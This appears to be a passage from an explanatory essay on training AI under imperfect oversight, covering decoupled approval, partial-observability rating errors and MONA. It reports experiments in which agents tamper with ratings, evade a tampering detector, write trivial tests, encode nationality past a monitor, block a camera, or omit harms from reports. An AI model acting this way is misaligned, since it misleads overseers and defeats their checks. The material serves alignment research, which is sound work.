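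An action can still change its own approval, for example by tampering with the device that records it. The supervisor could prevent this by rating every action before the AI carries it out, but the AI would then have to wait for her at each step. Decoupled approval lets her give her rating later, by asking her about a different action:

1. The AI draws two actions independently from its policy, the set of probabilities with which it currently chooses actions.
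2. It carries out one of them.
3. The supervisor rates the other one, the query, as a choice in the original situation.
4. Training makes the query more likely in proportion to the rating that reaches the AI.

Suppose the AI can either treat a patient, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper with the rating system, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. If the supervisor rates the action that the AI takes, treatment gets 1 and tampering gets 10. Now suppose she instead rates a query chosen independently of that action, and the AI currently tampers half the time. Tampering then adds 5 on average to every rating, whatever the query is. Treatment gets 6 on average and tampering gets 5, so the difference is 1, the same as between the ratings they deserve.

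In general, let δ(k) be the true approval for query k, c the amount that the action actually taken adds to the rating, and G(k) the change to the network that would make k more likely. The average update is

E[δ(k)·G(k)] + E[c]·E[G(k)].

The last term splits into two factors because the two actions are independent. E[G(k)] is zero because probabilities add up to 1. The tampering therefore drops out, and the AI learns only from true approval.

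The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every query. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises only the ratings of queries about itself, as when an AI persuades its supervisor that persuasion is good medicine. If such an action deserves a rating of 0 and adds 10 to its own ratings, its average rating is 10 times the probability that the AI takes it. This exceeds treatment's rating of 1 once the AI takes the action more than one time in ten. Below that level, training makes the action rarer. This is consistent with Uesato and colleagues' suspicion that decoupling could still work if the AI seldom takes such actions.

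They also assume the approval is accurate. Decoupling makes accurate approval harder, because the supervisor rates an action the AI may not have taken and has to imagine what would have followed.

The method was tested in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world where feedback passes through physical objects. The distance between two blocks encodes each rating, so an agent that moves a block changes its own rating. The task was to collect small apples and then unlock a door to reach a large one. An episode counted as tampering if the rating the agent received was ever off by more than 10.

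| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards it could tamper with | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards it could not tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

Replacing rewards with approval produced most of the improvement. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of an agent that could not gain from tampering. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Agents trained on approval of their own actions didn't seek out the blocks, but they tampered when they came across them.

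The detector had caught all the tampering when the researchers tested it on a separate agent. But the agent trained against it learned to shift the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The approval in these experiments came from a network that had learned the task from the true rewards, so it was accurate by design. A human supervisor with an incomplete report would not have that advantage, and decoupling does not give her the missing facts.

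### When the rater sees only part of the outcome

An overseer who doubts that she can imagine an action's consequences may prefer to wait and rate the ones she can see. In the version of this approach that Lang and colleagues analysed in 2024, the rater knows that she sees only part of what happened, forms beliefs about the rest, and bases her rating on the value she then expects.

Let J be the average true value of the AI's behaviour and J_obs its average rating. Then

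J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻,

where E⁺ is the average amount by which she overrates the behaviour and E⁻ the average amount by which she underrates it. Now compare the behaviour with the highest true value to the behaviour with the highest rating. In moving from one to the other, J can't rise and J_obs can't fall. Unless both behaviours are best on both measures, the difference must grow, so the rater must overrate more, underrate less, or both.

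Suppose careful treatment is worth 8, but the rater scores it 6 because much of it happens at night when the rater is away. Heavy sedation is worth 3 but gets a 9, so training reinforces sedation. Lang and colleagues call this pattern deceptive inflation, and it doesn't require an intention to deceive.

Reducing how much the rater underrates the AI's work can also make the outcome worse. Suppose the AI moves all treatment into the rater's working hours. This disturbs the patients' rest and lowers the true value to 7, but the treatment now looks like 7 to the rater as well. If the hospital bans heavy sedation, training will favour this schedule over careful treatment, which the rater scores at only 6. Lang and colleagues use the term overjustification for an AI giving up some value to make its good work more visible.

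The rater makes omission errors here, since seeing the whole ward would correct her. Her beliefs about the part she can't see also stay fixed while training changes the AI, so she still takes a quiet ward as a good sign after sedation has become common. Designers could in principle correct her ratings by modelling what she sees and infers from it, but they would need an accurate model of her beliefs.

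### Judging by foresight

Google DeepMind's researchers took the opposite approach and kept later results out of the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an AI to choose the action that maximises

immediate reward + expected later rewards.

With MONA, the AI maximises

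immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the results, of how much the action will help later on. The training is short-sighted but the overseer is not. An AI trained this way can still carry out long plans, as long as each step looks worthwhile to her in advance.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. For example, an AI might switch off a patient's alarm and then neglect the patient to save money. In ordinary training, the reward for saving money also reinforces switching off the alarm, because that step made the saving possible. Under MONA, the reward for switching off the alarm depends only on the overseer's judgment of that step, and she doesn't have to work out what the AI would do next.

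This also avoids the contest between an AI and its monitor. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an AI that makes money by emailing malicious software, while a scanner checks everything it sends. Ordinary training against the scanner could teach the AI to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no more approval than leaving it uncompressed, even if the overseer had never thought about compression.

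In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model rated the tests for correctness but ignored how much they covered. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, Gemini typically repeated one trivial test ten times. Given a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. When trained with MONA instead, Gemini earned less reward, but its programs did better on tests it had not written. The researchers had told Gemini to act as a bad programmer in both training runs, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

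Another experiment used invented loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

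MONA reached roughly 0.4. Ordinary training exceeded that, although a monitor detected almost no references to nationality. The model had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily when the applicant was English, and then to reject applicants with gloomy descriptions.

Because these applications were artificial, the researchers could make a counterfactual check that is impossible in real life. They changed only the nationality and ran the models again. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely moved. Both models had received the same ratings at each step, so the difference came from how far back training passed the rewards.

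In the third test, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid monitored by a camera. The agent earns a point per box, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from data DeepMind released, that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did what the designers wanted 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent cheated 0% of the time and did what the designers wanted 99.9% of the time.

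### What MONA costs

MONA makes it difficult or impossible for an AI to learn a brilliant strategy if the overseer can't see the point of it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder at first, but it turned out to be excellent. Christiano expected a cautious overseer to cause this kind of loss, and the experiments don't measure how large it would be on realistic tasks.

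The AI can still become better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action is the result an expert would achieve by taking over afterwards. An AI that always picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval does at least as well as the expert from every starting point, because its choice at each step is at least as good as the expert's.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where developers can probably still detect and correct reward hacking. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that lists the answers the tests expect, so developers have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

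The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. The table lists the options that Farquhar and colleagues consider, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Basis for approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself | It rules out good plans that she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful the step will be if the AI continues | It rules out good plans that she can't follow |
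| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, advises her | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a trick |
| She finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result | The AI can nudge her into completing a trick unawares |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | Any trick that works in the simulator earns approval |
| She waits for the real result | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

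They expect the second option in the table to be right in many cases, and used that kind of approval in the main experiments. In a variation on the loan task, they kept the training as short-sighted as before but made the approval depend on results. A separate model with fixed weights made the decision, and they used the outcome as approval. The AI soon learned to slant its summaries so that this model would in effect decide by nationality.

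Approval can also be too poor to teach the agent to do the task reliably. In the box-pushing grid, the DeepMind team had computed the approval from a policy that already solved the task correctly. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced it with simple classifiers trained to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

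Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. He also points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result therefore doesn't show whether imperfect approval would still prevent cheating by a competent agent.

### Why foresight depends on the report

Rating by results can correct an overseer's mistake even if she never learns what she missed. Suppose the AI proposes combining two drugs that it knows interact badly, leaves the interaction out of its report, and the patients fall ill. If the overseer rates by results, the rating drops and training discourages the combination. If she rates by foresight, the plan earns the same high approval every time, because the patients' illness doesn't affect the reward.

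| Plan | True value | Rating by visible results | Rating by foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful treatment | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Heavy sedation | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Interacting drugs, interaction left out of the report | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The overseer selects sedation when rating by results and the interacting drugs when rating by foresight. If the report had mentioned the interaction, the overseer would have rated that plan 3 in advance, and careful treatment would have received the highest rating. Rating by foresight therefore needs a report that screens off whatever the AI knows about the consequences. A false report is also harder to catch, because the overseer doesn't check it against later results.

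MONA gives the AI no reason to write such a report. Leaving out the interaction raises the approval for that step, so the omission is a single-step hack, and Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that MONA prevents those. They suggest that the AI could explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer rates it, but warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely. MONA would therefore need a separate reward for disclosure, such as the one OpenAI used for confessions.

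The overseer could also study the results without using them to rate the actions that produced them. She might learn from the sick patients that the two drugs interact, and give a lower rating to the next plan that combines them. This would help her correct some errors in her foresight, at least for harms she can see and actions that come up again. But her later ratings would depend on how earlier results had looked, so she could come to approve of sedation after seeing a ward full of quiet, sedated patients.
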